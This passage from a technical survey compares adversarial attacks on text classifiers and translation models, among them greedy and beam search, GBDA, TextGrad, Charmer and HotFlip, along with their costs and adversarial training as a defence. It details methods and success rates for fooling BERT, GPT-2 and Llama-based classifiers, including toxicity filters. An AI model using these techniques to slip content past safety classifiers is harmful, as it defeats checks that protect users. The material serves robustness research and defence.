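The joint method had the highest success rate in every row, and at a budget of 20% it took about a fifth to a quarter as long as greedy search. Noise in the classifier's output, rather than interactions between words, may explain the difference. Lei and colleagues left 5% dropout on during the attack, so the same text could get a different score each time. They suggest that the effect of one replacement was too small to distinguish from this noise, while five replacements at once had a clearer effect.

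The noise is a serious problem for greedy search, which picks the highest of thousands of measurements. Among 7,500 draws of normally distributed noise, the highest is typically almost four standard deviations above the mean. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, some useless replacement will appear to gain nearly 0.08 and will usually beat one with a true gain of 0.05. Five replacements that each gain 0.05 would together gain about 0.25 if their effects were additive, which is easy to distinguish from the noise. The joint method could therefore do better than greedy search even if the words did not interact.

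The news results fit this explanation. Quadrupling the budget raised the success rate of greedy search by only 2.2 percentage points, as would happen if noise determined most of the later replacements. On Yelp, however, the same change raised it from 12.7% to 45.0%, so greedy search sometimes made progress despite the noise. Repeating the test with dropout off would show how much of the joint method's advantage remains.

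The budget check may also have favoured the joint method. The published loop checks the limit only at the start of each round. In a 100-word review with a limit of five words, the attack could replace five words, pass the next check because it had not exceeded the limit, and replace five more. If the code worked this way, some of the success at a budget of 5% came from edits beyond the limit.

Xu, He and colleagues (2023) provide a cleaner comparison in *Probabilistic Categorical Adversarial Attack and Adversarial Training*. They attacked a character-level classifier on AG's News, used the gradient to select positions, and then searched those positions either greedily or by trying every combination of 70 characters. With three edits, greedy search succeeded on 56.1% of texts and the full search on 67.8%. With four, the figures were 67.5% and 79.2%.

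Both searches selected positions the same way, so the gain of about 12 points probably comes from evaluating the edits together. But the average time rose from 0.5 to 151 seconds for three edits, and from 0.6 to 7,551 seconds for four, because four positions give 24 million combinations. Trying every combination is therefore practical for several words with short lists of synonyms, but for only two or three characters.

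### Turning choices into probabilities

A relaxation lets the attacker avoid listing every combination of edits. For each position, the attacker stores a probability for every option, including the original character or word. Sampling one option per position from these probabilities produces a text. The attacker then adjusts the probabilities to raise the expected loss, which is the average loss over texts sampled this way.

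The expected loss accounts for interactions that the gradient at the original text misses. Take the earlier pair of complementary edits, which raised the loss by 0.2u + 0.2v + 0.9uv. If the attacker makes them independently with probabilities p and q, the expected increase is:

0.2p + 0.2q + 0.9pq

The slope with respect to p is 0.2 + 0.9q, where p and q are the probabilities of the two edits. It equals the ordinary first-order estimate of 0.2 when q is 0, and rises to 0.65 when q is 0.5 because half of the sampled texts then contain the other edit. Raising either probability increases the slope for the other, so gradient steps can move both towards 1.

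Averaging over texts also doesn't, in principle, reduce the highest loss an attack can reach. If we hold the probabilities at all other positions fixed, the expected loss is a weighted average over the options at one position, so putting all the weight on the option with the highest expected loss can't lower it. Doing this for each position in turn gives a single text whose loss is at least as high as the original expected loss.

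There are far too many possible texts to average over, so the attacker has to use samples. Sampling a word is a discrete choice, so gradients cannot pass through it. The usual solution is the Gumbel-softmax trick.

The trick starts from a score θ for each option, where a higher score means a higher probability. If we add a random number g from a Gumbel distribution to each score, choosing the option with the highest total is the same as sampling from the probabilities. Gumbel-softmax replaces that choice with a set of weights:

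weight of option j = exp((θⱼ + gⱼ)/T) / sum of the same expression over all options

Here T is a temperature. If the totals for three options are 2, 1 and 0, the weights at T = 1 are 67%, 24% and 9%. At T = 0.25, the first option gets 98%. The model then receives the weighted average of the three embeddings, and the backward pass can compute how each score should change. A low temperature keeps the input close to a real text, while a higher one gives smoother gradients.

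### GBDA

Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, used this trick in an attack called GBDA. GBDA stores a score for every token in the vocabulary at every position, so a text of 50 tokens with a vocabulary of 30,000 has 1.5 million scores. At each position, the original token starts with a score of 12 or 15 and all others start with 0, which with this vocabulary gives the original token a probability of about 84% or 99%, respectively.

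The attack takes 100 gradient steps, averaging over ten samples at each step. It lowers the correct label's score relative to the highest wrong one, with one penalty that rises as the text becomes less probable under a language model and another that rises as the words' representations in context move away from those of the original text. Finally, it draws up to 100 real texts from the probabilities and stops at the first one the attacked model gets wrong.

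On AG's News, this attack lowered the accuracy of a BERT classifier from 95.1% to 2.5% and that of a GPT-2 classifier from 94.8% to 6.6%. On film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 93.0% to 3.0%. Sampling many texts from the probabilities takes little compute, so Guo and colleagues also optimised the probabilities on GPT-2 and tried the samples on BERT. BERT's accuracy on AG's News fell to 8.8% after an average of 107 queries. BERT-Attack, which searches for replacements using BERT's own outputs, lowered it to 10.6% after 213.

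However, GBDA does not limit the number of edits, so these figures are weak evidence of robustness to a fixed number of edits. The penalties also do not guarantee that the edits preserve the meaning. In one news item about the European Union's accession talks with Turkey, the attack replaced "Turkey" with "Barcelona" and "European Commission" with "eurozone Union", and the classifier's label changed from World to Business. A reader would probably still choose World, but the talks described in the edited item make no sense.

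The size of the vocabulary may also limit how well GBDA finds pairs. With an initial score of 12 for the original token, any particular replacement starts with a probability of about 1 in 190,000. If two particular replacements help only together, each is almost never present at first, so making the other more likely barely improves the expected loss. Short lists of candidates should make such pairs easier to find.

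### Learning which positions to edit

GBDA selects positions to edit by moving probability away from their original tokens. Other relaxations separate the choice of position from the choice of replacement. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) presented an early example, the Gumbel Attack, in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*. They trained one network to select positions and another to select replacements, using gradients from the classifier under attack. Once trained, the networks can edit new texts without running the classifier.

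The Gumbel Attack was the fastest method that Yang and colleagues tested, even counting training time, but it was less effective than their greedy attack. With two words changed in each film review, the greedy attack lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 75 percentage points and the Gumbel Attack by about 25. One reason may be that the Gumbel Attack has to learn a general rule for choosing edits, while the greedy attack tests replacements on each text. Training on the film reviews with the Gumbel objective alone was also too noisy, so Yang and colleagues first trained the replacement network to imitate greedy choices on 1,000 examples.

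*TextGrad* (Hou, Jia and colleagues, 2022) optimises the probabilities separately for each text. Each position i has a probability zᵢ of being edited and a set of probabilities for its candidate replacements. A language model supplies the candidates. The sum of the zᵢ cannot exceed the budget.

If the weights add up to more than the budget after a gradient step, TextGrad subtracts the same amount from every weight and sets negative results to 0. It chooses the amount so that the new total equals the budget. For example, with a budget of 2, weights of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1 add up to 2.4. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives 0.8, 0.7, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 2. A position with a weak effect therefore loses its weight as others gain.

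TextGrad computes each gradient by drawing 20 texts from the current probabilities, running the classifier forward and backward on each, and averaging the results. Each text is made of whole words, so the classifier never receives a mixture. Each text also already contains a random selection of edits, so its gradient gives a first-order estimate of how other edits would work alongside them. The average shows which edits help across many combinations. When Hou and colleagues removed this sampling, the success rate fell by 6% to 14%, more than when they removed random restarts.

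The main attack takes 20 steps and needs 400 forward and 400 backward passes per attempt. It then draws 20 final texts and keeps the most fluent one that fools the classifier. If none does, it restarts from different probabilities, up to ten times.

The next table shows success rates against a BERT sentiment classifier on SST-2. The greedy search and HotFlip used the same method as TextGrad to generate candidates.

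| Words allowed to change | HotFlip | Greedy | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.3% | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| 10% | 27.5% | 49.2% | 56.8% |
| 15% | 39.8% | 68.5% | 77.7% |
| 20% | 49.7% | 80.8% | 88.7% |
| 25% | 56.1% | 87.8% | 93.5% |
| 30% | 60.0% | 90.1% | 95.8% |

Choosing edits jointly can't explain all of this advantage. TextGrad's lead over greedy search is largest on SST-2, where sentences have around 20 words and a 5% budget usually allows only one edit. The greedy method here ranks the words by importance once and then works through them in that order, so it can miss a less important word that has a better replacement. TextGrad compares positions and replacements together, and it can also restart when it fails. A full greedy search that tests every replacement at every step would be a stronger comparison.

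With a budget of 25%, TextGrad also beat the greedy method on AG's News, by 74.5% to 60.4%. A black-box attack using Bayesian optimisation did slightly better, at 74.7%. GBDA reached 70.3% on the same BERT classifier, although it had no hard limit on its edits.

### From probabilities back to text

Relaxations that give the model weighted averages of word embeddings can find a mixture that fools the model even when no real word does. Suppose the attacker moves a share t of the weight from the original word to a new one, and the loss rises by 4t(1 − t). An equal mixture raises the loss by 1, but either word alone leaves it unchanged. The optimiser will settle on the equal mixture, and the gain will disappear when the attacker replaces the mixture with either word.

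Lowering the temperature makes such mixtures rarer, but GBDA still optimises an approximate loss. Guo and colleagues note that some sampled texts fail to fool the model even after the optimisation succeeds, so the attack draws up to 100 texts and checks each one with a forward pass.

Sampling each position independently can also combine words that don't belong together. Suppose "New York" and "Los Angeles" would both be good replacements for the name of a city, so each word has a probability of 50% at its position. Half of the samples will then be "New Angeles" or "Los York". With separate probabilities for each position, the choice of the second word can't depend on the first.

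Treating the edits as independent can also stop the optimisation early. In the earlier XOR example, where two edits cancel when made together, the expected increase is p + q − 2pq. If both probabilities reach 0.5, both slopes are zero and the expected increase is 0.5, although making only one edit would give 1. Noise in the sampled gradients may move the probabilities away from this point. But if both end up slightly above 0.5 and the attacker takes the most likely option at each position, the text will contain both edits and the increase will be zero.

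Even with useful probabilities, it may take many samples to find the right text. Suppose five edits must occur together, each with a 50% probability, and the other 195 characters must stay unchanged, each with a 99% probability. Only about 0.4% of samples meet both conditions, so 100 samples have only a 36% chance of including one. The optimisation has to make most choices nearly certain before sampling works reliably. Xu, He and colleagues plotted the probabilities for a few features in a network-security dataset and found one clearly favoured option for each, which suggests optimisation can achieve this in practice.

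Converting tokens to text and back can change them. In an example from Guo and colleagues, the attack chooses the tokens "jui" and "cy", which spell "juicy", but the model's tokenizer splits that word into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens. Guo and colleagues measured accuracy after splitting the text again, so their reported accuracies account for these changes.

GBDA and TextGrad also only replace tokens, because their probabilities refer to fixed positions and an insertion would shift every later token. *Character-level White-Box Adversarial Attacks against Transformers via Attachable Subwords Substitution* (2022) makes smaller spelling changes by splitting vulnerable words into subword tokens. It then uses Gumbel-softmax to choose new subwords, with penalties for changes in appearance and length. The attacker can thus alter part of a word even though the model has no separate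 input for each character.

### Why budgets are hard to enforce

TextGrad's limit on the weights controls the average number of edits, but an individual sample can contain more. In the example with weights of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, the average is 2, but the chance of making all three edits is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 28%. An implementation with a strict budget of 2 has to reject samples with three edits or remove an edit from them.

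The probabilistic categorical attack by Xu, He and colleagues uses a penalty instead. Their stated aim is to raise the expected loss while keeping the probability of reaching or exceeding a chosen number of edits low. That probability is difficult to optimise directly, so they replace it with a sum over positions:

penalty sum = −ln(k₁) − ln(k₂) − … − ln(kₙ)

where kᵢ is the probability of keeping the original character at position i. The attack lowers its objective when this sum exceeds a threshold. Xu, He and colleagues treat the sum as an approximation of the number of edits, but it can be a poor one. Because the positions are independent, it equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the sampled text contains no edits at all.

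Suppose one position has a 1% chance of keeping its character and all others are certain to stay the same. The penalty sum is 4.6 and the average number of edits is 0.99. If 20 positions instead each have an 80% chance of staying the same, the sum is 4.5 but the average is 4 edits. The penalty is slightly lower in the second case, even though the attack makes about four times as many edits on average. The penalty also becomes infinite if the attack is certain to edit a position.

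Xu, He and colleagues deal with this by trying several thresholds and drawing 100 samples for each. They count a success only if a sample stays within the budget. The table shows their results for the character-level classifier on AG's News. Both search methods select positions by how much changing them affects the loss. One then searches greedily over changes at those positions, and the other tries every combination.

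| Edits allowed | Greedy | Every combination | Relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2% (15 seconds) | 41.2% (15 seconds) | 46.3% (16 seconds) |
| 2 | 60.7% (15 seconds) | 67.4% (22 seconds) | 67.3% (16 seconds) |
| 3 | 66.3% (16 seconds) | 75.9% (356 seconds) | 76.7% (19 seconds) |
| 4 | 74.5% (16 seconds) | 83.1% (19,160 seconds) | 84.7% (18 seconds) |
| 5 | 86.6% (16 seconds) | over 10 hours | 90.2% (17 seconds) |

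The relaxation took about the same time however many edits were allowed, and with two or more edits it roughly matched the search over every combination. It could do better than that search because the search fixes its positions before trying any combinations. With five edits, the relaxation beat greedy search by 3.6 points. The gradient-guided greedy search was the fastest method, taking less than a second, but with five edits it succeeded on only 72.3% of texts.

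In *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers*, Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2021) also turn the limit on edits into a penalty, using a learned estimate of edit distance. Exact edit distance has no useful gradient, so they trained a network to predict the number of word changes between two texts. Their attack adjusts the last layers of a language model and samples new sentences from it. The penalty is lowest when the predicted distance is one word, but the attack can exceed that distance if doing so helps enough to fool the classifier. In one of their examples, it changed the review "flat, misguided comedy" to "witty and misguide good comedy". This takes four word edits and arguably makes the review positive, in which case the classifier's new label is correct.

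## What the search costs in practice

Studies of text attacks measure search effort in different units, such as queries, passes or seconds, so an attack that looks efficient in one unit may look inefficient in another. An attack can also look efficient in all of them because it makes more edits than other attacks or fails on the difficult texts.

### What to count

A query is one forward pass, meaning one run of the attacked model on one text. Query counts leave out backward passes. A backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass if it computes only the input gradient, and about twice as much if it also computes gradients for the model's weights, which an attacker doesn't need. A gradient-guided greedy search with 20 edits makes 21 queries, but with its 20 backward passes it does the work of about 41 to 61 forward passes. This is partly why greedy search saved queries but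 little time in the translation experiment by Ebrahimi and colleagues.

Backward passes also need more memory. In a forward pass, the software can discard each layer's output once the next layer has used it, but a backward pass needs the outputs of all layers. Fewer texts then fit on the processor at once, which slows down a search that keeps many texts.

Wall-clock time includes all of this, but it also depends on the hardware and on how many texts the attack can process at once. A few difficult texts can also greatly raise the average. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues timed BERT-Attack on SST-2, it averaged 240 seconds per sentence with a standard deviation of 1,763 seconds, so a small number of sentences must have taken most of the time.

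The number of edits needs similar care, because papers usually average it over successful attacks only. On RTE, a dataset of sentence pairs, the fast version of Charmer averaged 1.36 character edits against BERT and the full version averaged 1.55. The fast version succeeded on 89.55% of the texts and the full version on 97.01%, so the full version's average includes harder texts that the fast one failed to break.

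### The same permitted edits for every search

New attacks often combine a new search with new rules about which replacements are allowed, so a higher success rate could come from either. For example, the paper that introduced TextFooler compared it with GeneticAttack, but the two attacks use different models to filter out bad replacements. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) ran each search under the same rules in *Searching for a Search Method*.

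The attacks targeted BERT and an LSTM on Yelp reviews and on single sentences from film reviews, and BERT alone on SNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Replacement words came from counter-fitted embeddings, WordNet (a database of synonyms) or HowNet (a database that breaks word meanings into basic components). Combining the five pairs of model and dataset with the three sources of replacements gave 15 settings, all with a similarity threshold of 0.9.

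The searches that need the least computation rank the words once and then go through them in order, testing the permitted replacements for each word and keeping the best. One way to rank the words is to replace each in turn with an "unknown word" token and measure how far the probability of the correct label falls, which takes one query per word. Another is to use the length of the gradient at each word, which takes one backward pass for the whole text.

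Greedy and beam search test every replacement for every unchanged word at each step, using only forward passes. Particle swarm optimisation keeps 60 edited texts, changes them at random and mixes them with the best texts found so far.

The table gives success rates against BERT, with the average number of queries per successful attack in brackets.

| Search | Yelp, embeddings | Film reviews, HowNet | SNLI, embeddings |
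|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% (61) | 48.8% (49) | 18.3% (5) |
| Ranked by gradient | 33.2% (55) | 56.6% (46) | 18.8% (5) |
| Ranked by unknown-word token | 33.2% (187) | 53.6% (58) | 19.3% (22) |
| Greedy | 39.5% (810) | 78.6% (214) | 19.8% (7) |
| Beam of 4 | 42.0% (2,857) | 80.6% (392) | 20.1% (12) |
| Beam of 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 81.2% (632) | 20.1% (18) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 82.4% (2,039) | 20.1% (1,248) |

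On Yelp and the film reviews, the rankings did best when the attacker could make only a few queries, but greedy and beam search did better with larger query budgets. For a review of 150 words with five permitted replacements each, an attacker who ranks the words first needs 200 queries to rank them all and replace ten, while greedy search needs 750 queries to choose its first replacement. The number of queries grows with the square of the text's length for greedy search, but only in proportion to the length for a ranking.

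SNLI was an exception. Greedy search needed only seven queries there, probably because the texts are short and few replacements pass the similarity threshold. Search with the unknown-word ranking needed 22, about 17 more than with a random order, so most of its queries were used to rank the words.

The two rankings had the same success rate on Yelp, but the gradient ranking used 55 queries, 132 fewer than the other. This count slightly understates the computation because it omits the single backward pass, which is equivalent to one or two queries. Query counts understate the computation much more for attacks that compute a new gradient after every edit.

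The gradient often gave a poor ranking. The unknown-word ranking matched or beat it in 12 of the 15 settings. For BERT on SNLI with HowNet replacements, the attack succeeded on 68.4% of texts with the gradient ranking and 82.6% with a random order. As in the joint attack by Lei and colleagues, a large gradient at a word doesn't mean that any permitted replacement will help. The similarity threshold also limits the total change to the text, so a poor early replacement can rule out a better one later.

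### What a wider beam buys

Doubling the beam width from 4 to 8 nearly doubled the number of queries on Yelp but barely raised the success rate:

| Model and replacements | Success, beam of 4 | Success, beam of 8 | Queries, beam of 4 | Queries, beam of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, embeddings | 42.0% | 42.7% | 2,857 | 5,546 |
| BERT, HowNet | 95.0% | 95.6% | 10,766 | 19,810 |
| BERT, WordNet | 65.9% | 67.3% | 5,033 | 9,674 |
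| LSTM, embeddings | 53.2% | 53.5% | 2,313 | 4,516 |

The gain of 1.4 points for BERT with WordNet was the largest in any of the 15 settings. In the first row, the wider beam would successfully attack seven more reviews out of every 1,000 but use about 1.2 million more queries, not counting queries from failed attacks.

Yoo and colleagues suggest that attacks on transformers may be approximately submodular. The small gains from wider beams fit this idea, but they don't show that beam search came close to the best result. For BERT on Yelp, particle swarm optimisation had a higher success rate than the beam of 8, by 4.5 points with embedding replacements and 7.6 points with WordNet, so the beam must have missed a successful set of replacements in at least that share of the reviews. But on average across settings, particle swarm optimisation made 6.3 times as many queries as the beam of 8 (leaving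 out one outlier) and gained only 1.2 points.

Extra queries also reduced the number of edits. Among the Yelp reviews that every search attacked successfully using embedding replacements, the beam of 8 changed 3.20% of the words and greedy search changed 3.41%. The unknown-word ranking changed 6.48% and a random order changed 8.18%. The rankings would therefore look worse under a strict limit on edits.

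Yoo and colleagues recommend rankings when texts are long or time is short, and beam search or particle swarm optimisation otherwise. Their benchmark doesn't include a beam search that estimates the effect of each replacement from a gradient, as HotFlip does, so it doesn't show how that method compares with the others.

### Cheaper rankings since 2025

Recent work has tried to reduce the number of queries a ranking needs. An earlier method, BinarySelect, removes each half of a text in turn, keeps the half whose removal affects the prediction more, and repeats until one word is left. Finding one influential word in a 128-word text this way takes 14 queries, compared with 128 for testing each word separately.

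*Overcoming Black-box Attack Inefficiency with Hybrid and Dynamic Select Algorithms* (Belde, Ramkumar and Rusert, 2025) uses a size threshold to choose between halving and testing every word. Across four datasets and six models, the best version needed 25.82% fewer queries on average without making the attack less effective. The saving is much smaller than in the 128-word example, probably because most attacks need to change several words and must also test replacements for them.

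*Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) compares three word-replacement attacks. In one test, the target was a convolutional classifier with an accuracy of 76.83% before the attacks.

| Attack | Accuracy after attack | Words changed | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | 44.28% | 13.68% | 15.56 |
| BAE | 27.58% | 12.85% | 59.25 |
| GAversary (genetic algorithm) | 5.82% | 21.37% | 91.72 |

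A2T ranks words by gradient, so its query count leaves out a backward pass, but including that pass wouldn't change the order of the three methods. The genetic algorithm did the most damage, but it also changed many more words than the other two, so we can't tell from these figures how much of its advantage came from a better search.

Query counts are most informative when the attacker can see only the predicted label and has no gradient. *LBA* (2026) and *PivotAttack* (2026) present attacks for this situation and compare them with earlier attacks under limited query budgets.

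### Charmer: searching characters without gradients

Charmer tests each slot with a space and then tries every character in the most promising slots. The standard version keeps 20 slots, applies the edit with the highest loss and repeats the process until the model gives the wrong label.

The AG's News texts in this study contain 82 different characters. For a text of 200 characters, finding the slots takes 401 forward passes. Trying all 82 characters and a deletion in each of 20 slots takes another 20 × 83 = 1,660, so each edit takes 2,061 passes in total. A gradient-guided beam search with a width of 10 needs fewer than 400 passes for 20 edits, but only on a model that reads characters.

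Abad Rocamora and colleagues chose 20 slots after testing values from 1 to 70 on SST-2, where sentences have about 214 slots on average. The success rate with one edit kept rising as they added slots, but only slowly beyond 20. Choosing the slots with a test character took about 0.25 seconds longer than choosing them at random and worked much better.

They then compared Charmer with other attacks on a BERT classifier for AG's News, using one A100 graphics processor. Charmer could make up to 20 edits, and the other attacks used their default settings. The other attacks included two earlier character attacks, DeepWordBug, which puts random typos into the words it ranks as most important, and a greedy attack by Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, which looks for the best character edit at each step. Similarity in the table is a sentence encoder's score, with a maximum of 1.

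| Attack | Success | Edit distance | Similarity | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charmer | 98.51% | 3.68 | 0.95 | 8.74 |
| Charmer-Fast (one slot) | 95.86% | 4.85 | 0.92 | 3.12 |
| Greedy (Pruthi) | 90.02% | 6.25 | 0.86 | 49.47 |
| DeepWordBug | 60.51% | 11.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| TextGrad | 85.85% | 55.38 | 0.77 | 7.98 |
| TextFooler | 78.98% | 53.18 | 0.84 | 3.75 |
| GBDA | 42.09% | 17.76 | 0.93 | 13.86 |

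Edit distance is a harsh measure for attacks that replace whole words, because it counts characters. Replacing "good" with "terrific" is one edit for a word-level attack but adds 8 to the edit distance. If each replaced word adds about seven, TextGrad's average of 55 corresponds to about eight words. GBDA's edit distance is nearly five times Charmer's, but its similarity score is almost as high.

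The difference in success rates is also hard to interpret, because Charmer can make edits that TextGrad and GBDA cannot. The table therefore doesn't show that forward passes work better than gradients when both kinds of attack can make the same edits. Typos alone don't explain Charmer's success either, because DeepWordBug also makes them and succeeded on only 60.51% of texts.

A comparison on SST-2 comes closer to isolating the effect of the search. The greedy attack by Pruthi and colleagues can't change the first or last letter of a word, edit short words, edit the same word twice or use anything except lowercase letters. When Charmer followed the same rules, its success rate fell from 100% to 96.65% and its average number of edits rose from 1.47 to 1.86. The greedy attack reached 90.94% with 2.22 edits. The comparison still favoured Charmer, because the greedy attack could replace letters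 only with their neighbours on the keyboard.

GBDA's result depends heavily on the setup. Guo and colleagues measured a success rate of about 97% against BERT on AG's News, and Hou and colleagues measured 70.3%, compared with 42.09% here. The three studies used different models and settings, so a single figure is a poor guide to how strong the attack can be.

Running time doesn't always track the number of passes, so both matter. For a 200-character text, Charmer makes an average of 3.68 edits, which take about 7,600 forward passes, and Charmer-Fast makes 4.85, which take about 2,300. Charmer uses 3.2 times as many passes and takes 2.8 times as long. But in the setup that Hou and colleagues describe, one TextGrad attempt takes only 400 forward and 400 backward passes, and TextGrad was hardly faster than Charmer. Restarts and the language model that TextGrad uses to propose replacements probably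 explain part of this. TextGrad also has to finish each gradient step before starting the next, while Charmer can test all its candidates for an edit together.

Testing every slot takes longer in larger models because each forward pass is slower. For Llama 2-Chat 7B, used as a sentiment classifier on SST-2, Abad Rocamora and colleagues first masked each token to find the ten most important ones, then tested only slots within those tokens. This cut the average time of Charmer-Fast from 3.32 to 1.47 seconds and barely changed the success rate, which fell from 95.60% to 95.47%. On QNLI, a question-answering dataset, the time fell from 10.30 to 5.66 seconds, but the success rate also fell, from 96.82% to 93.51%.

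They also tried a relaxation that gives each candidate text a weight, feeds the model a weighted average of the texts' embeddings, and adjusts the weights by gradient. It performed worse than testing the candidates directly.

### Training a model to imitate HotFlip

An attacker who has to alter many texts can train a second model to choose the edits. Gil and colleagues ran HotFlip on 13,815 toxic comments and recorded each flip it made. They trained a small recurrent network to predict the position and new character of each flip from the text before it. To attack a new comment, the attacker applies the flip the network predicts as most likely and repeats, without computing a gradient of the classifier.

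They trained one such imitator on flips from the slower HotFlip variant that uses forward passes. The imitator took 12 milliseconds per flip on a GTX 1080 Ti graphics processor. The times in the table were calculated from this figure and the relative speeds in the paper. The column for ordinary comments leaves out those that mostly repeat profanities.

| Method | Flips, all comments | Flips, ordinary comments | Seconds per attack |
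|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | 5.05 | 1.88 | 0.06 |
| HotFlip, greedy | 13.8 | 2.24 | 1.0 |
| HotFlip, beam of 5 | 4.6 | 2.18 | 1.2 |
| HotFlip, beam of 10 | 4.5 | 2.16 | 2.3 |
| HotFlip with forward passes | 3.2 | 1.66 | 6.5 |

The imitator was 108 times faster than the search it learned from, but it needed about 60% more flips. It still needed far fewer flips than greedy HotFlip, although both choose one flip at a time and never go back. This is probably because the imitator learned from a search that kept several texts and checked their true losses, so its training examples contained better choices than greedy search makes. Imitators trained on the ordinary beam searches needed more flips, 8.6 for a beam width of 5 and 7.5 for a width of 10.

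These speeds don't include the time needed to prepare the imitator. At 6.5 seconds per attack, running HotFlip on all 13,815 training comments would take about 25 hours. The imitator therefore saves time overall only after about 14,000 further attacks, plus enough to make up for the time spent training it. It could suit a developer who needs a very large set of altered texts, but not one who wants to test a classifier on a thousand.

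### Predicting the gradient

In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) replace only the backward pass. They compute true gradients for a set of training texts and fit a linear formula that predicts the gradient from the model's internal state at an intermediate layer. For a new text, they run the model only up to that layer and apply the formula, so they also skip the rest of the forward pass.

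In tests on language models, using predicted gradients made attacks much faster but often less successful. With a single gradient step on the embeddings, successful attacks per second rose from 0.65 to 4.11 for one model, while the success rate fell from 12.6% to 6.8%. Predicted gradients worked less well with more steps, which Ciosek and colleagues attribute to errors that build up over the steps. An attack that needs many edits could have the same problem.

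The errors mattered less when the attack used the predicted gradient only to shortlist token replacements, then chose among them using forward passes. The success rate stayed about the same, and successful attacks per second roughly doubled wherever the attack worked at all. This fits the earlier evidence that gradients are more useful for narrowing the candidates than for picking the best one.

In one setup, preparing the predictor took between 159 and 260 seconds. The faster attacks made up for that time after 1,280 to 2,113 texts. But each predictor works for only one model and one objective, so a developer who retrains a classifier on successful attacks may have to fit a new predictor after each round.

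## Testing models that were trained or filtered against edits

Developers defend text models against edits in two main ways. Adversarial training adds attacked texts, with their correct labels, to the training data. Filtering corrects misspellings, or replaces words with codes that typos rarely change, before the text reaches the model. Either defence can do well in one test but fail against an attack that makes more edits, searches more thoroughly or uses a kind of edit the defence was not designed to handle.

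### An attack inside the training loop

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss on the training texts. Adversarial training tries to lower the loss on the worst permitted version of each text:

minimise over the weights: average over training texts x of ( maximum of J(x′) over permitted edits x′ of x )

The inner attack looks for x′. The outer update then holds x′ fixed and changes the weights as in ordinary training. The attack has to run again throughout training, because each update changes which edits do harm.

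The inner maximum is the same hard search problem as before, but the trainer has to solve it millions of times. For AG's News, Ebrahimi and colleagues trained on 108,000 items for up to 25 rounds, or up to 2.7 million attacks. To choose 40 flips in a 200-character text, a one-shot attack needs one forward and one backward pass, greedy search needs 40 of each, and a beam search of width 10 needs 391 of each.

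For translation, Ebrahimi and colleagues report that one-shot adversarial training took three times as long as normal training. That is about what we would expect, since it needs three rounds of passes, one on the clean text, one for the attack and one on the attacked text. By the same count, training with the beam search needs 393 rounds, so a run that normally takes one day would take more than a year.

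An inner attack that relies on a single gradient ignores interactions between edits. It also allows the model to lower its training loss without learning to resist harmful edits, by changing its gradient so that the attack picks harmless ones. If the loss becomes nearly flat around the original text, the estimated effects of all edits are close to zero, and their ranking means little. A gradient-guided test would then make the model look more robust than it is.

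### Trained on one-shot flips, tested with beam search

In HotFlip's adversarial training, Ebrahimi and colleagues flip 20% of the characters in each training text, a share they tuned on held-out data. They test on the full AG's News test set, using beam search with only flips.

They compared this with training on random character edits and with training that moved the characters' embeddings slightly in a direction that raises the loss. The second method produces inputs that match no real text. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a similar method for a model that finds names in text, and notes that the method works as a penalty in the loss rather than as extra training data.

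| Training | Errors on clean texts | Attack success | Accuracy after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% | 1.7% |
| Random character edits | 8.60% | 95.63% | 4.0% |
| Embedding noise | 8.03% | 87.43% | 11.6% |
| One-shot flips | 7.65% | 69.32% | 28.3% |

(The last column follows from the other two if the success rate counts only texts that the model first got right.)

Training on one-shot flips helped more than the alternatives and also reduced errors on clean texts, but the attack still succeeded on about seven texts in ten. Ebrahimi and colleagues call the remaining error unacceptable and say it arises mainly because the beam search is stronger than the attack used in training.

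That explanation is plausible but can't be confirmed from the table, which has no result for a one-shot attack on the trained model. If one-shot flips rarely fooled that model, the stronger search would explain most of the remaining failures, but if they often did, the model had not learned to resist even the attack used to train it.

The number of flips may also matter. If the test kept the 10% budget of the main HotFlip experiment, the training texts had twice as many flips as the test texts. A text with 40 flips picked from one gradient differs considerably from a text with eight flips that a search picked one after another, so training on the first may not help much against the second.

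### Trained and tested with the same attack

In the translation study, Ebrahimi and colleagues used one-shot edits in both training and testing. The attack makes one edit in every word, using flips, insertions, deletions and swaps in proportions based on real typos. They trained the models on both clean and attacked sentences, because training on attacked sentences alone gave poor translations of clean text.

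The table shows BLEU scores for French. "Scrambled" means that each word's letters are in random order. The mixed model was trained on gradient-guided edits, real typos and scrambled words.

| Training | Clean | Real typos | Scrambled | Random edits | Gradient-guided edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.54 | 19.17 | 4.75 | 6.85 | 5.36 |
| Random edits | 34.48 | 21.59 | 6.82 | 32.62 | 13.60 |
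| Gradient-guided edits | 37.15 | 23.65 | 7.78 | 32.72 | 31.94 |
| Mixed | 37.81 | 30.27 | 34.42 | 32.00 | 30.01 |

Training on gradient-guided edits raised the score under attack from 5.36 to 31.94, with almost no loss on clean text. The score rose from 5.50 to 26.51 for German and from 5.93 to 19.42 for Czech. This looks far better than the result for the news classifier, but the attack was also far weaker. Ebrahimi and colleagues did not test the trained translation models against attacks that use greedy or beam search, so the gain does not show that the models would resist them.

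The trained French model scored only 0.78 points lower on gradient-guided edits than on random ones. The published scores don't show whether the model resists both kinds of edit or whether its gradient no longer identifies the harmful ones. In the second case, a search that measured the true loss would find the harmful edits that the gradient misses.

The results on scrambled words suggest that the protection is narrow. The model scored 7.78 on scrambled text. Scrambling usually changes several letters of a word, while the training attack changed each word once. The mixed model did much better, but it had seen scrambled words in training.

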